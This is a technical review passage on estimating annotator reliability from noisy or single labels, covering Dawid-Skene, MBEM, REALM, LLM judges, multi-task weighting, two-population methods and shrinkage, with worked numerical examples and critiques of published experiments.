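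It does so with two main conditions. Each class needs a near-specialist among the annotators, and it needs a near-*anchor point*, an item whose content leaves almost no doubt that it belongs to that class. Both conditions matter in the earlier example, where an annotator who is right 80% of the time appears perfect if the network learns to reproduce their errors. If a second annotator really is perfect on both classes, their probability of saying toxic is 0 or 1 on the clearest comments. The classifier must then make equally definite predictions on those comments, so the first annotator can no longer appear perfect.

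The theorem also requires items drawn independently, annotators assigned to them at random, a network flexible enough to approximate the true classifier, and enough labels for the network's complexity. The remaining error depends on how far the specialists and anchor points are from perfect. The order of the classes is still ambiguous.

Conditional independence is not on the list. The cross-entropy loss has a separate term for each label, so it doesn't use the rate at which annotators agree. But under the model, an annotator's errors still depend on an item only through its true class. That assumption is false if several annotators mislabel the same blurry images.

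### Judges whose scores are only available as totals

Recent work on language models as judges shows that the kind of data matters a great deal. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask whether judges' scores can rank other models, called candidates, without gold labels. Their theorems use only how often each judge gives each score to each candidate, not which items the judges agree on.

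With two score levels, such as pass and fail, a single imperfect judge is enough to rank the candidates if it is better than chance and has the same confusion matrix for every candidate. A candidate with more good answers then always gets more passes, so the ranking is identifiable even though the true pass rates are not. If judges may treat their own answers differently, two judges and four candidates are enough.

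With three or more levels the order is no longer identifiable in general, however many judges there are. Suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 30%, 40% and 30% of candidate P's answers, and to 38%, 20% and 42% of candidate Q's. These are the candidates' true average scores under two assumptions about the judge:

| Judge | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Gives a third of the true 2s a score of 1 | 2.20 | 2.14 |

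Both judges fit the observed scores exactly, but they imply opposite rankings of P and Q. More answers from P and Q would not determine which ranking is correct, but item-by-item agreement between several judges might, under the conditions of the earlier theorems.

Since the theory cannot settle such cases, Vossler and colleagues put a prior distribution on the judges' quality and checked how much the ranking changed as they varied that prior. The rankings were stable on some of the five benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and SummEval (summaries), but not on Omni-MATH (mathematics problems).

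## Few annotators, one label per item and short records

Methods that rely on agreement need items that several annotators have labelled. Many projects have few or none, because a second label for an old item costs as much as a first label for a new one. When every item has just one label, there are no agreement rates to calculate.

### Why expectation-maximisation rates everyone as perfect

With one label per item, the Dawid-Skene probability of that label is

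P(annotator j says l) = Σₖ π(k) · Cⱼ(k, l)

When each item has one label, the likelihood depends only on how often each annotator uses each label, so even unlimited labels would determine nothing beyond those rates. Suppose 30% of comments are toxic and an annotator calls 30% of them toxic. The annotator may be right every time, or may ignore the comments and say "toxic" at random 30% of the time. The likelihood is the same in both cases.

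When each item has only one label, EM estimates that all the annotators are perfect, as Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*. EM usually starts from the majority vote, which here is each item's only label. The M-step therefore compares each annotator's labels with themselves and finds no errors. The E-step then gives every label a probability of 1, and later rounds change nothing.

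This answer may also fit the labels poorly. Suppose we divide thousands of comments at random between two annotators, and one labels 30% of theirs toxic and the other 50%. Both sets contain about the same share of toxic comments, so at least one annotator must be making errors. Other confusion matrices would reproduce both rates exactly, but EM cannot reach them because it never changes a zero in a matrix. Smoothing removes the zeros, but many solutions then fit equally well, so the result depends on the smoothing and the starting values. This is why Ghiasvand and colleagues leave Dawid-Skene out of their single-label comparisons.

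### The classifier as a second opinion

Although no two annotators label the same comment, many of them label similar comments. A classifier trained on everyone's labels can therefore predict what annotators usually say about a comment of a given kind, and we can compare each annotator's label with that prediction. Khetan and colleagues call their version of this idea Model Bootstrapped EM (MBEM). It has six steps:

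1. **Start.** Give each class a weight equal to its share of the item's votes. With one label per item, the chosen class has weight 1.
2. **Train.** Fit the classifier, using these weights in the loss.
3. **Predict.** Take the classifier's top answer for each training item as the true label.
4. **Count.** Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix from how often they gave each label to items of each predicted class. Estimate the class frequencies from the predictions too.
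5. **Reweight.** Use Bayes' rule, with the new matrices and the annotators' labels, to calculate the probability of each class for every item. These probabilities are the new weights.
6. **Repeat** from step 2. Two rounds were enough in the experiments.

The joint method of Raykar and colleagues also uses the classifier's prediction for an item as evidence about that item's label. MBEM uses the predictions only to rate the annotators and to estimate the class frequencies. If the two classes are equally common and an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 0.8 labels a comment "toxic", MBEM gives that comment weights of 0.8 for toxic and 0.2 for fine, whatever the classifier predicted for it.

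When an annotator guesses, the weights are equal. Khetan and colleagues note that the label then has no effect, because the loss is the same for every classifier. This is true of the loss in their theorem, which counts errors, but not of cross-entropy, where equal weights pull the prediction towards 50% and so make the classifier less confident. In REALM, by contrast, a label from an annotator with weight 0 has no effect on the model.

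One of their simulations shows why the method can work when most labels are wrong. They divided the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated annotators. Each annotator was either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who guesses among the ten classes. If a fifth are hammers, 28% of the labels are correct and each wrong class gets 8%. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will therefore mostly learn the right answers. If it gets 60% of the photographs right, hammers will agree with it on about 60% of their photographs and spammers on about 10%. With about 500 labels per annotator, these rates have standard errors of around two percentage points or less, so the two groups are easy to tell apart.

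The estimated accuracies are too low, however, because MBEM counts the classifier's mistakes against the annotators. On a yes-or-no question, a classifier and an annotator who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of items, so MBEM would estimate the annotator's accuracy at 82%. This doesn't change the ranking of annotators as long as the classifier is better than chance and its errors are independent of theirs.

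A network that has memorised its training labels causes the opposite problem. It agrees with every label, so every annotator looks perfect again. Khetan and colleagues therefore require a classifier that fits the correct labels well and the wrong ones badly.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for MBEM covers two equally common classes whose frequencies are known in advance. It also assumes the following:

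- Annotators receive items at random, and their errors depend on an item only through its true label.
- The best classifier of the chosen type has an error rate of at most 1/4.
- The chosen type of classifier has a finite VC dimension V, which is a measure of its flexibility.
- Each training and counting step uses fresh items. (The practical algorithm reuses the same ones.)

Let N be the total number of labels and r the number per item. If N is large enough, then after two rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most

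C√r / (1 − 2β) · (√(V/N) + √(log(1/δ)/N))

Here C is a constant and β measures how much error remains in the reweighted labels. The theorem also bounds the error in every entry of the confusion matrices.

The constants make these guarantees weak in practice. Among other conditions, N must be at least 4,096 · m · log(64m/δ) for m annotators. With 100 annotators and δ = 0.05, this is about 48,000 labels per annotator, whereas about 500 were enough in the simulations. The bound on the confusion matrices includes 16 times the error rate of the best classifier, so it is at least 0.16 if that classifier is wrong on 1% of items. The proof also requires the annotators' average error rate to be below one half, which excludes three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on a yes-or-no question.

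The theorem does help with a practical choice, which is whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more labels per item. Suppose all annotators have the same accuracy a. With one label per item and plenty of data, 1 − 2β approaches (2a − 1)², so the first factor in the bound, apart from C, approaches 1/(2a − 1)². These are its values for one and three labels per item:

| Accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
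|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 0.825 | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 0.7 | 6.25 | 4.67 |

Khetan and colleagues conclude that one label per item is best when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. They derive this threshold by comparing upper bounds on the error rather than the errors themselves, and they assume that extra unlabelled items cost nothing.

In their experiments, single labels were best at much lower accuracies. On CIFAR-10, when a fifth of the annotators were hammers, MBEM had its lowest error when the labels were spread over as many photographs as possible, one each. A comparison method, which trained the same network on soft labels from ordinary EM, did better with five labels per photograph than with one, because EM needs repeated labels to rate the annotators. With one label per photograph, MBEM nearly matched a version given the true confusion matrices. MBEM's advantage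 was smaller when each annotator was a hammer on some classes and a spammer on others, and it disappeared when every photograph had many labels.

Single labels were also best on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where 1,000 simulated annotators supplied a fixed total of 1.2 million labels. Khetan and colleagues considered it nearly hopeless to estimate a full 1,000-by-1,000 confusion matrix for each annotator from about 1,200 labels, so they let annotators confuse a class with only a few others, which reduced each matrix to 10 by 10.

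The only test with real annotators used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. With about nine workers' labels per photograph, the F1 scores were as follows:

| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.447 |
| MBEM | 0.451 |
| True labels | 0.512 |

MBEM closed about 23% of the gap between majority vote and true labels, and Dawid-Skene closed about 18%. MBEM's advantage over majority vote and Dawid-Skene was larger when each photograph had few labels. With a fixed budget of 35,000 annotations, one label per photograph again gave the best results.

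### What the classifier finds easy to learn

MBEM works only if the classifier learns the pattern in the correct labels more easily than it learns the annotators' mistakes. The simulations meet this condition because their mistakes are random and have no pattern, but real annotators may make mistakes that are easy to learn.

Suppose 60% of annotators call a comment toxic whenever it contains a swear word, and the other 40% read carefully and are always right. The swear-word rule is wrong on 20% of comments. On those comments, most labels are wrong and follow a very simple rule, so the classifier learns the rule. The careful annotators then agree with the classifier on 80% of comments, and the others on 100%. More labels would only make these misleading estimates of reliability more precise.

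A simple classifier that only counts words can represent "contains a swear word" but not irony or quotation, so it may learn the swear-word rule even if only a minority of annotators use it. The same labels can therefore produce different reliability estimates with different classifiers. The identifiability theorem in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* doesn't require repeated labels either, but it assumes the anchor points and class specialists described earlier.

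### When the inverted answers fit better

On a yes-or-no question, the wrong answers can be just as easy to learn as the right ones, because they are the right ones reversed. With annotators of accuracy 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, REALM's loss is then lower for the reversed answers, as the earlier comparison of losses showed. This remains true when the three annotators label separate items, because the loss has a separate term for each label. To see why the reversed answers give a lower loss, suppose the annotators label equal numbers of items and the classifier can learn either set of answers perfectly.

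If an annotator agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, the best weight is 0.8, and the expected log-likelihood per label is 0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1 = −0.325. If an annotator agrees only 10% of the time, a weight of −0.8 would fit just as well, but REALM's weights can't be negative. The best allowed weight is 0, which gives ln 0.5 = −0.693.

| Accuracy | Weight with true answers | Log-likelihood | Weight with inverted answers | Log-likelihood |
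|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.8 | −0.325 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.8 | −0.325 |
| Average | | −0.570 | | −0.448 |

If weights could be negative, all six values would be −0.325 and the two solutions would tie, which is ordinary label swapping. Ruling out negative weights breaks the tie in favour of the answers that most annotators follow. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, those are the true answers, but with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 the tie remains.

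The results on PIQA, the dataset of two-choice questions, show that a language model really can learn the inverted answers. These are the test accuracies of the large model after ordinary training, which ignores annotators' identities:

| Annotators' accuracies | Share of labels that are correct | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 63% | 75.1% |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 50% | 52.0% |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 37% | 26.3% |

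If we reversed all of the last model's answers, 73.7% would be right, almost as many as the first model got right. This makes sense because 63% of the last model's training labels were wrong.

REALM avoided this outcome in the main experiments, reaching 76.5% with the large model and 65.7% with the base model. The base model needed a high learning rate for the annotators' weights to do so. The full comparison of rates, with annotators of accuracy 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, shows that PIQA is the most sensitive dataset (test accuracy in percent):

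| Dataset | Options | Rate 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 40.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 37.0 | 44.2 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| ARC | 4 | 40.6 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 46.3 |

Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute PIQA's sensitivity to weak identifiability. They argue that the model's prediction and the uniform guess are most similar when there are only two options, so the data provide little information about the weights. They note that even the reliable annotator's weight on PIQA was only 0.28, and that separating the annotators at all requires a high learning rate.

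The inverted solution explains some results that weak identifiability doesn't. If the data contained little information about the weights, REALM with slow weights should do about as well as ordinary training, which scored 46.3% with the base model. It did worse at all three low rates, scoring well below the 50% expected from guessing. The gradients suggest that once the model leans towards the inverted answers, the unreliable annotators gain weight and the reliable one loses it, which pushes the model further towards those answers.

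The two solutions also differ in likelihood. The base model is right on only 67.7% of PIQA items even after training on true labels. If it could learn the inverted answers equally well, their advantage would be about 0.014 per label instead of 0.12. Over the 12,800 training labels, that is still a log-likelihood difference of about 170, and a difference of 5 already means a factor of about 150 in probability. When REALM does well on PIQA, training has therefore probably reached the solution with the lower likelihood.

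### One reliable annotator in a larger pool

With more than two options, the closest thing to inversion is a model that rules out the correct answer and treats the others as equally likely. Annotators who are right only 10% of the time follow such a model, but it predicts their labels only slightly better than a uniform guess. We can calculate how many of these annotators are needed for each reliable one before this solution fits better than the truth. The table compares this number with REALM's accuracy when one annotator is right 90% of the time and two, four or nine others are right 10% of the time. Plain training ignores annotators' identities, and each question has one label.

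| Dataset | Options | Unreliable annotators needed | REALM: pool of 3 | 5 | 10 | Plain: pool of 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 1 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 43.6 | 46.3 | 42.4 | 39.5 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 4.7 | 49.4 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 19.5 |
| ARC | 4 | 13.1 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 37.9 | 32.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 13.1 | 57.9 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 28.0 | 20.9 |
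| RiddleSense | 5 | 31.2 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 25.0 | 20.5 |

In the pool of ten, only 18% of the labels are correct, so the correct answer to a four-option question is the least common one. REALM still scores 53.2% on OpenBookQA, where it gives the reliable annotator a weight of 0.74, compared with 0.004 for the others. On all three datasets with four or five options, this annotator has the highest weight with every random seed and pool size.

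Ghiasvand and colleagues blame weak identifiability for REALM's decline on PIQA too, but another of their experiments suggests that the number of annotators and the difficulty of telling them apart are not the main problem. When they spread the annotators' accuracies evenly from 0.9 down to 0.1, REALM's accuracy on PIQA stayed between 65.1% and 65.7% with three, five and ten annotators, although neighbouring annotators in the largest pool differed in accuracy by only 0.09. When accuracies are spread this way, the true and inverted answers fit the labels equally well, so the model's initial bias towards one or the other can determine which it learns.

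The weights from the failed PIQA runs would be a direct test of whether the model learned the inverted answers. If it did, the unreliable annotators should have higher weights than the reliable one. Ghiasvand and colleagues do not report these weights.

A few gold items would usually prevent this failure. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 gets at least three of five gold items right 99% of the time, and one with an accuracy of 0.1 does so less than 1% of the time. If the annotator who does well on the gold items has a weight near 0, the model has probably learned the inverted answers.

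### Short records

It takes far fewer gold items to determine which solution is right than to measure an individual's accuracy. If an annotator with accuracy a labels n gold items, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 0.8 measured on 20 items, this is 0.09, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.92. Unlike a lack of identifiability, this sampling error shrinks as the annotator labels more items.

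Sampling error can make equally good annotators look very different. Suppose 50 annotators are all right 80% of the time and each labels 20 gold items. We should expect three or four to score at least 95%, and one or two to score 60% or less. Each annotator would have to label about 150 gold items to separate an accuracy of 80% from one of 70% by two standard errors.

Describing an annotator's reliability in more detail means estimating each number from fewer of their labels. Suppose an annotator gives 200 labels, spread evenly over six tasks that share five equally common classes, and we know all the true labels. The last column gives the standard error of each estimate when the true value is 0.8.

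| Quantity | Labels behind it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 200 | 0.03 |
| One row of an overall confusion matrix | 40 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy on one task | 33 | 0.07 |
| One row of a confusion matrix for one task | about 7 | 0.15 |

When a row has seven labels, the less common errors usually don't appear in it. If the annotator makes a particular mistake on 5% of the items in a class, that mistake will be missing from the row about 70% of the time. A class that makes up only 5% of items has fewer than two labels in its row.

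Hiring more annotators doesn't solve this problem, because each one adds another accuracy to estimate. A project could collect a million labels from 50,000 people and still have only 20 from each. The classifier might become very good, which would remove one source of error in judging the annotators, but each annotator's estimated accuracy would still have a standard error of 0.09.

One way around this is to share information between annotators, either by shrinking estimates towards a group average or by using fewer separate values. Chen and colleagues take the second approach, learning two prototype confusion matrices from everyone's labels and estimating only how often each annotator follows each prototype. For their dataset with 38 annotators and five classes, this means 40 matrix values and 38 proportions instead of 760 matrix values. They report an average accuracy about 3% higher than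 earlier methods over 11 datasets. However, a mixture of two prototypes cannot represent a confusion that only one annotator makes.

### Short records in preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how short records affect reliability scores. Its method, RGPO, fits Dawid-Skene to preference votes with three classes: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. An annotator's score is the average of the three diagonal entries of their confusion matrix, so someone who guesses gets about 1/3.

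Huang and colleagues applied it to MultiPref, which has 41,844 votes by 227 annotators on 10,461 pairs of responses. The mean score was 0.646, and most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. A few annotators scored below 0.4, which is close to guessing. Huang and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. The average annotator gave 184 votes, but an annotator with only six is scored on about two votes per class.

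RGPO then uses the scores to weight the training pairs. It discards pairs whose most probable true label is a tie. For the rest, it calculates what share of the total reliability score supports each response, leaving out annotators who voted for a tie. The entropy H of these two shares is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when support is evenly divided. The pair's weight in the training loss is

½ · (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

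With the default λ = 1, this formula gives weights from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for full agreement.

The calculation does not account for how many votes a score is based on. Suppose three annotators with scores of 0.65 prefer one response and a fourth prefers the other. If the fourth also scores 0.65, the pair's weight is 0.59. If the fourth scores 0.3 only because of a short record, the weight rises to 0.70. The formula is also unsuitable for data with one vote per pair. A single vote is always unanimous, so the pair gets the maximum weight of 0.88 even if the annotator has the lowest score in the project.

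Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two benchmarks that measure how often a model's answers beat those of a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
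|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Without the Dawid-Skene step | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Without the pair weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid-Skene step, which determines both the preferred response and which pairs are ties. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple aggregation to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 1,750 fewer pairs. Removing ambiguous pairs may therefore explain part of the improvement, even if the reliability scores are poor. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter based on annotators' own confidence. That filter scored 36.1% and 45.2%, but it removed only 4% of the individual votes. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs as RGPO, starting with those with the closest votes.

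Huang and colleagues' other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so they used each annotation's position in an item's list instead. This gave six "annotators" with scores from 0.479 to 0.699. If different people fill the same position on different items, each score is an average over those people and a poor measure of any one of them. Huang and colleagues describe the positions as practical substitutes and show that scoring patterns differ between positions.

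### Filling in missing labels

Some recent methods for sparse annotation predict each annotator's missing labels. *QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trains one network with a small set of learned numbers for each annotator. The network compares these sets during training, so patterns from other annotators can improve its predictions for those with few labels. On AMER, a collection of video clips labelled with emotions, it predicted annotators' labels with an average accuracy of 84%. Randomly removing 40% of the labels reduced its accuracy to 66% and that of the best earlier method from 79% to 58%.

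These accuracies measure how predictable an annotator is, not how often they are right. Someone who calls every clip "neutral" would be perfectly predictable. On AMER, the network predicted labels with 92% to 95% accuracy for the ten annotators who had labelled about 1,000 clips each, but only 40% to 61% for the three who had labelled more than 5,000 each. We can't tell from these accuracies which group was better at recognising emotions.

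Filled-in labels can still help with aggregation. In another test, the same researchers hid 40% of AMER's test labels. The majority vote on the remaining labels matched the vote on the complete data for 81% of clips, and adding the network's predictions raised this to 88%. These percentages measure agreement with the original majority, which may itself be wrong.

*SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that fills in an annotator's missing labels from the predictions for similar annotators. It measures similarity by Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between two annotators on items they both labelled, so it can't start from data with one label per item. Even in its own test dataset, which has about two labels per video, annotators share few videos. The annotator with the shortest record labelled 201 of the 2,311 videos, and most of the others labelled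 about 545. If annotators received videos at random, the kappa between this annotator and each of those others would come from only about 47 shared videos, for labels with eight classes.

SimLabel improved the accuracy of predicting annotators' labels on this dataset from 86% to 90% with the best of three networks. But it adds its most confident predictions to the dataset and recalculates the similarities. Because an annotator's predicted labels come from similar annotators, they tend to increase the measured agreement between that annotator and the similar ones. A reliability estimate that included these predictions would count this as independent agreement, so it should use only the labels that annotators gave.

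## What combining several tasks adds

An annotator with 20 labels on one task may have hundreds on others. Whether those other labels help with the first task depends on what carries over between tasks. The annotator's skill might carry over, but so might a pattern in the items, such as coherent summaries also tending to be relevant.

### A separate weight for every annotator and task

REALM's multi-task version doesn't assume that any skill carries over. In its loss, Ghiasvand and colleagues replace the mixture weight wⱼ with wⱼₜ, one cell of the reliability matrix:

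Loss = −Σ log [ wⱼₜ · P(y | item) + (1 − wⱼₜ)/Kₜ ]

Here Kₜ is the number of options in task t, and the task of each item is always known. The weights are separate, but the tasks can still affect one another through the language model. For example, training on science questions may improve the model's answers to riddles, which REALM uses to assess the annotators' riddle labels.

To test this version, Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 on ARC, OpenBookQA and RiddleSense together. Three simulated annotators followed one of three patterns:

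- **Specialists:** each annotator is right 90% of the time on one task and 10% on the other two.
- **Weak spots:** each annotator is right 10% of the time on one task and 90% on the other two.
- **Rotation:** each annotator is right 90% of the time on one task, 50% on another and 10% on the third.

With three model sizes and three types of error, this makes 27 settings. REALM beat plain fine-tuning in all of them, by an average of 4.9 points for specialists, 1.1 for weak spots and 2.2 for rotation. These are the accuracies on the combined test questions with uniform errors, in percent:

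| Pattern | Small: REALM | Small: plain | Base: REALM | Base: plain | Large: REALM | Large: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 27.9 | 25.2 | 42.4 | 38.4 | 61.4 | 54.9 |
| Weak spots | 28.6 | 28.4 | 44.1 | 42.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| Rotation | 28.2 | 26.7 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| True labels | 28.6 | | 46.1 | | 64.8 | |

The paper describes these figures as averages over five runs, but they look like averages over two. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so an average over five runs must be a multiple of 0.04 points. Many of the printed averages, such as 34.9, are not, while all of them are consistent with an average over two runs. The larger gains are far bigger than the spread between runs, but the smallest, of 0.1 or 0.2 points, mean little.

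Ghiasvand and colleagues report learned weights only for single tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well REALM recovered the matrix. They infer from the accuracy gains that the multi-task version found the pattern of expertise.

A better test would compare REALM's matrix of per-task weights with a version that has one weight per annotator. All three annotators are equally accurate when averaged over the three tasks, so the single-weight version would have little basis for weighting them differently. If it did much worse than the matrix version, the per-task weights would clearly matter. But the experiment compares REALM only with plain fine-tuning, which REALM could beat without a correct matrix. Even when all the weights are equal, its loss reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability.

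It is also unclear whether training on the tasks together helped. In the specialist pattern, each task has one annotator who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 10% of the time, just as in one of the single-task simulations. We can therefore compare the two for the large model with uniform errors:

| Dataset | REALM, one task at a time | REALM, three tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 57.6 | 62.1 |
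| OpenBookQA | 69.7 | 68.4 |
| RiddleSense | 60.4 | 52.8 |

The small and base models were less accurate on all three datasets when trained on them together. This may be because they trained less on each one. If the combined runs also lasted 200 steps, like the other simulations, those steps were split among the three datasets.

### The same skill on every task

The opposite assumption is that an annotator's error rates are the same on every task. This is much more restrictive, but it can make reliability identifiable with only two annotators.

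The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have two imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that giving both tests to two populations can reveal each test's error rates if the disease is more common in one population than the other. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, and Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to classifiers. For annotators, the two populations could be comments from two forums, with two annotators each marking every comment as toxic or fine.

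As before, two annotators on one forum give three free frequencies for five unknowns. The second forum adds three more frequencies. If the annotators' error rates stay the same, the only new unknown is the share of toxic comments there, so we have six frequencies and six unknowns. If the error rates can change, the second forum adds five unknowns, for a total of ten. (Evans counts eight pieces of data, but the four shares in each forum's table add up to 1, so only six are independent.)

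To solve the equations, let pₜ be the share of toxic comments on forum t. Let sⱼ be the probability that annotator j calls a toxic comment toxic, fⱼ the probability that they call a fine one toxic, and dⱼ = sⱼ − fⱼ. If annotators A and B err independently, then

- annotator j says "toxic" at a rate of fⱼ + pₜdⱼ
- the covariance between A's and B's answers is pₜ(1 − pₜ) · d_A · d_B

Let Δ = p₁ − p₂. Subtracting an annotator's rate on forum 2 from their rate on forum 1 removes fⱼ and leaves Δdⱼ. The product of these differences for A and B is Δ² · d_A · d_B. Dividing each forum's covariance by this product eliminates the annotators altogether:

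u = p₁(1 − p₁)/Δ²,  v = p₂(1 − p₂)/Δ²

Both u and v can be computed from the labels. Subtracting them gives 1 − p₁ − p₂ = (u − v)Δ. Combining this with p₁ − p₂ = Δ gives

p₁ = ½ + ½(1 − u + v)Δ

and substituting this into the formula for u gives

Δ² = 1 / [(1 − u + v)² + 4u]

Suppose we observe the following:

| | Forum 1 | Forum 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A says toxic | 62% | 34% |
| B says toxic | 46% | 22% |
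| Both say toxic | 38.6% | 14.2% |

A's rate differs by 0.28 between the forums and B's by 0.24, which multiply to 0.0672. The covariances are 0.386 − 0.62 × 0.46 = 0.1008 and 0.142 − 0.34 × 0.22 = 0.0672. Dividing each by 0.0672 gives u = 1.5 and v = 1, so Δ² = 1/6.25 and Δ is 0.4 or −0.4. If we take 0.4, the toxic shares are 60% and 20%, A recognises 90% of toxic comments and 80% of fine ones, and B recognises 70% and 90%.

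Taking −0.4 gives the same solution with the labels swapped. If either sign gives valid probabilities, both do, so Slote and Lee's suggestion to choose the sign on that basis doesn't work. Deciding between them still requires an extra assumption or some gold items.

The method fails when the two forums have the same share of toxic comments, because the second forum then only repeats the information from the first. Both annotators' differences are 0, and so are the denominators of u and v. Nearly equal shares make the estimates unreliable. If the shares were 60% and 57%, A's rates would differ by 2.1 points, about the standard error of that difference with 1,000 comments from each forum.

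It is harder to notice a failure when an annotator's skill changes. Suppose A is worse on forum 2, recognising only 80% of toxic comments and 70% of fine ones, while everything else stays the same. The equations still have an exact solution, and all its values are plausible:

| | True on forum 1 | True on forum 2 | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on toxic comments | 90% | 80% | 92% |
| A on fine comments | 80% | 70% | 68% |
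| B on toxic comments | 70% | 70% | 79% |
| B on fine comments | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Toxic share, forum 1 | 60% | | 50% |
| Toxic share, forum 2 | | 20% | 14% |

Both estimates for A lie outside the range of the true values, so neither can be an average of them. B's estimates are wrong too, although B's skill never changed. More labels would not reveal the problem, because six equations with six unknowns leave no spare equation for checking the fit.

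With a third forum, there are nine frequencies and only seven unknowns, so two equations are left to test the assumption. A third annotator is even more useful, because three annotators are usually enough to estimate the error rates on each forum separately. We can then check whether the rates agree across forums.

Evans considers constant error rates reasonable for a well-trained classifier, which he compares to a home pregnancy test, whose accuracy should not vary much between groups of users. The assumption is more plausible for two sets of comments with the same question than for two different questions, such as politeness and helpfulness. It also limits how a project with only one population can create a second. Slote and Lee divide the items into groups with similar features. These groups may well differ in class frequency, but they may also differ in difficulty, which would change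 the error rates.

### Shrinkage

Between separate reliabilities and identical ones, we can assume that reliabilities are similar. Shrinkage does this by taking a weighted average of an annotator's own result and a group mean:

estimate = ω · own result + (1 − ω) · group mean,  where ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

V is the sampling variance of the annotator's result, and τ² is the variance of true accuracy between annotators. Suppose the group mean is 0.8 and true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that τ² = 0.01. An annotator gets 60% of their gold items right:

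| Gold items | V | ω | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

V is 0.6 × 0.4 divided by the number of items. If an annotator has a perfect score, such as five out of five, this formula makes V 0 and the score isn't shrunk at all. Using the group mean to calculate V avoids this.

We can estimate τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed accuracies. Suppose each annotator labels 20 gold items, and the observed accuracies have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Sampling error alone would produce about that much spread, so the estimate of τ² is about 0 and each annotator's estimated accuracy is the group mean.

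To use information from other tasks, we can replace the group mean with a prediction based on the annotator's accuracy on those tasks. Suppose accuracy has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If we know an annotator's accuracy on the first task is 0.9, we would predict 0.85 on the second, with a variance of 0.0075 instead of 0.01. If they then get 60% of 20 gold items right on the second task, the estimate is 0.75 instead of the 0.71 we would get using the group mean. If the correlation were 0, accuracy on the first task would not change the estimate.

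We have to estimate the correlation between reliability on one task and reliability on another across annotators, which is feasible with hundreds of people who have worked on both tasks but not with five language models. Predicting reliability from this correlation can also mislead for specialists. If most people who are good at medical questions are also good at legal ones, the method will overrate a doctor who knows no law until the doctor has labelled enough legal questions.

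### Shrinkage for preference ratings

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to people who rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It works across raters on one task rather than across tasks. A reward model r, trained on everyone's preferences, scores each answer, and a straight line converts that score into rater j's rating:

rating = αⱼ · r(answer) + βⱼ + noise

The offset βⱼ is higher for generous raters, and the slope αⱼ is higher for raters whose scores change more for a given change in reward. Raj fits both separately for each rater, then uses the formula above to shrink each estimate towards the group's value.

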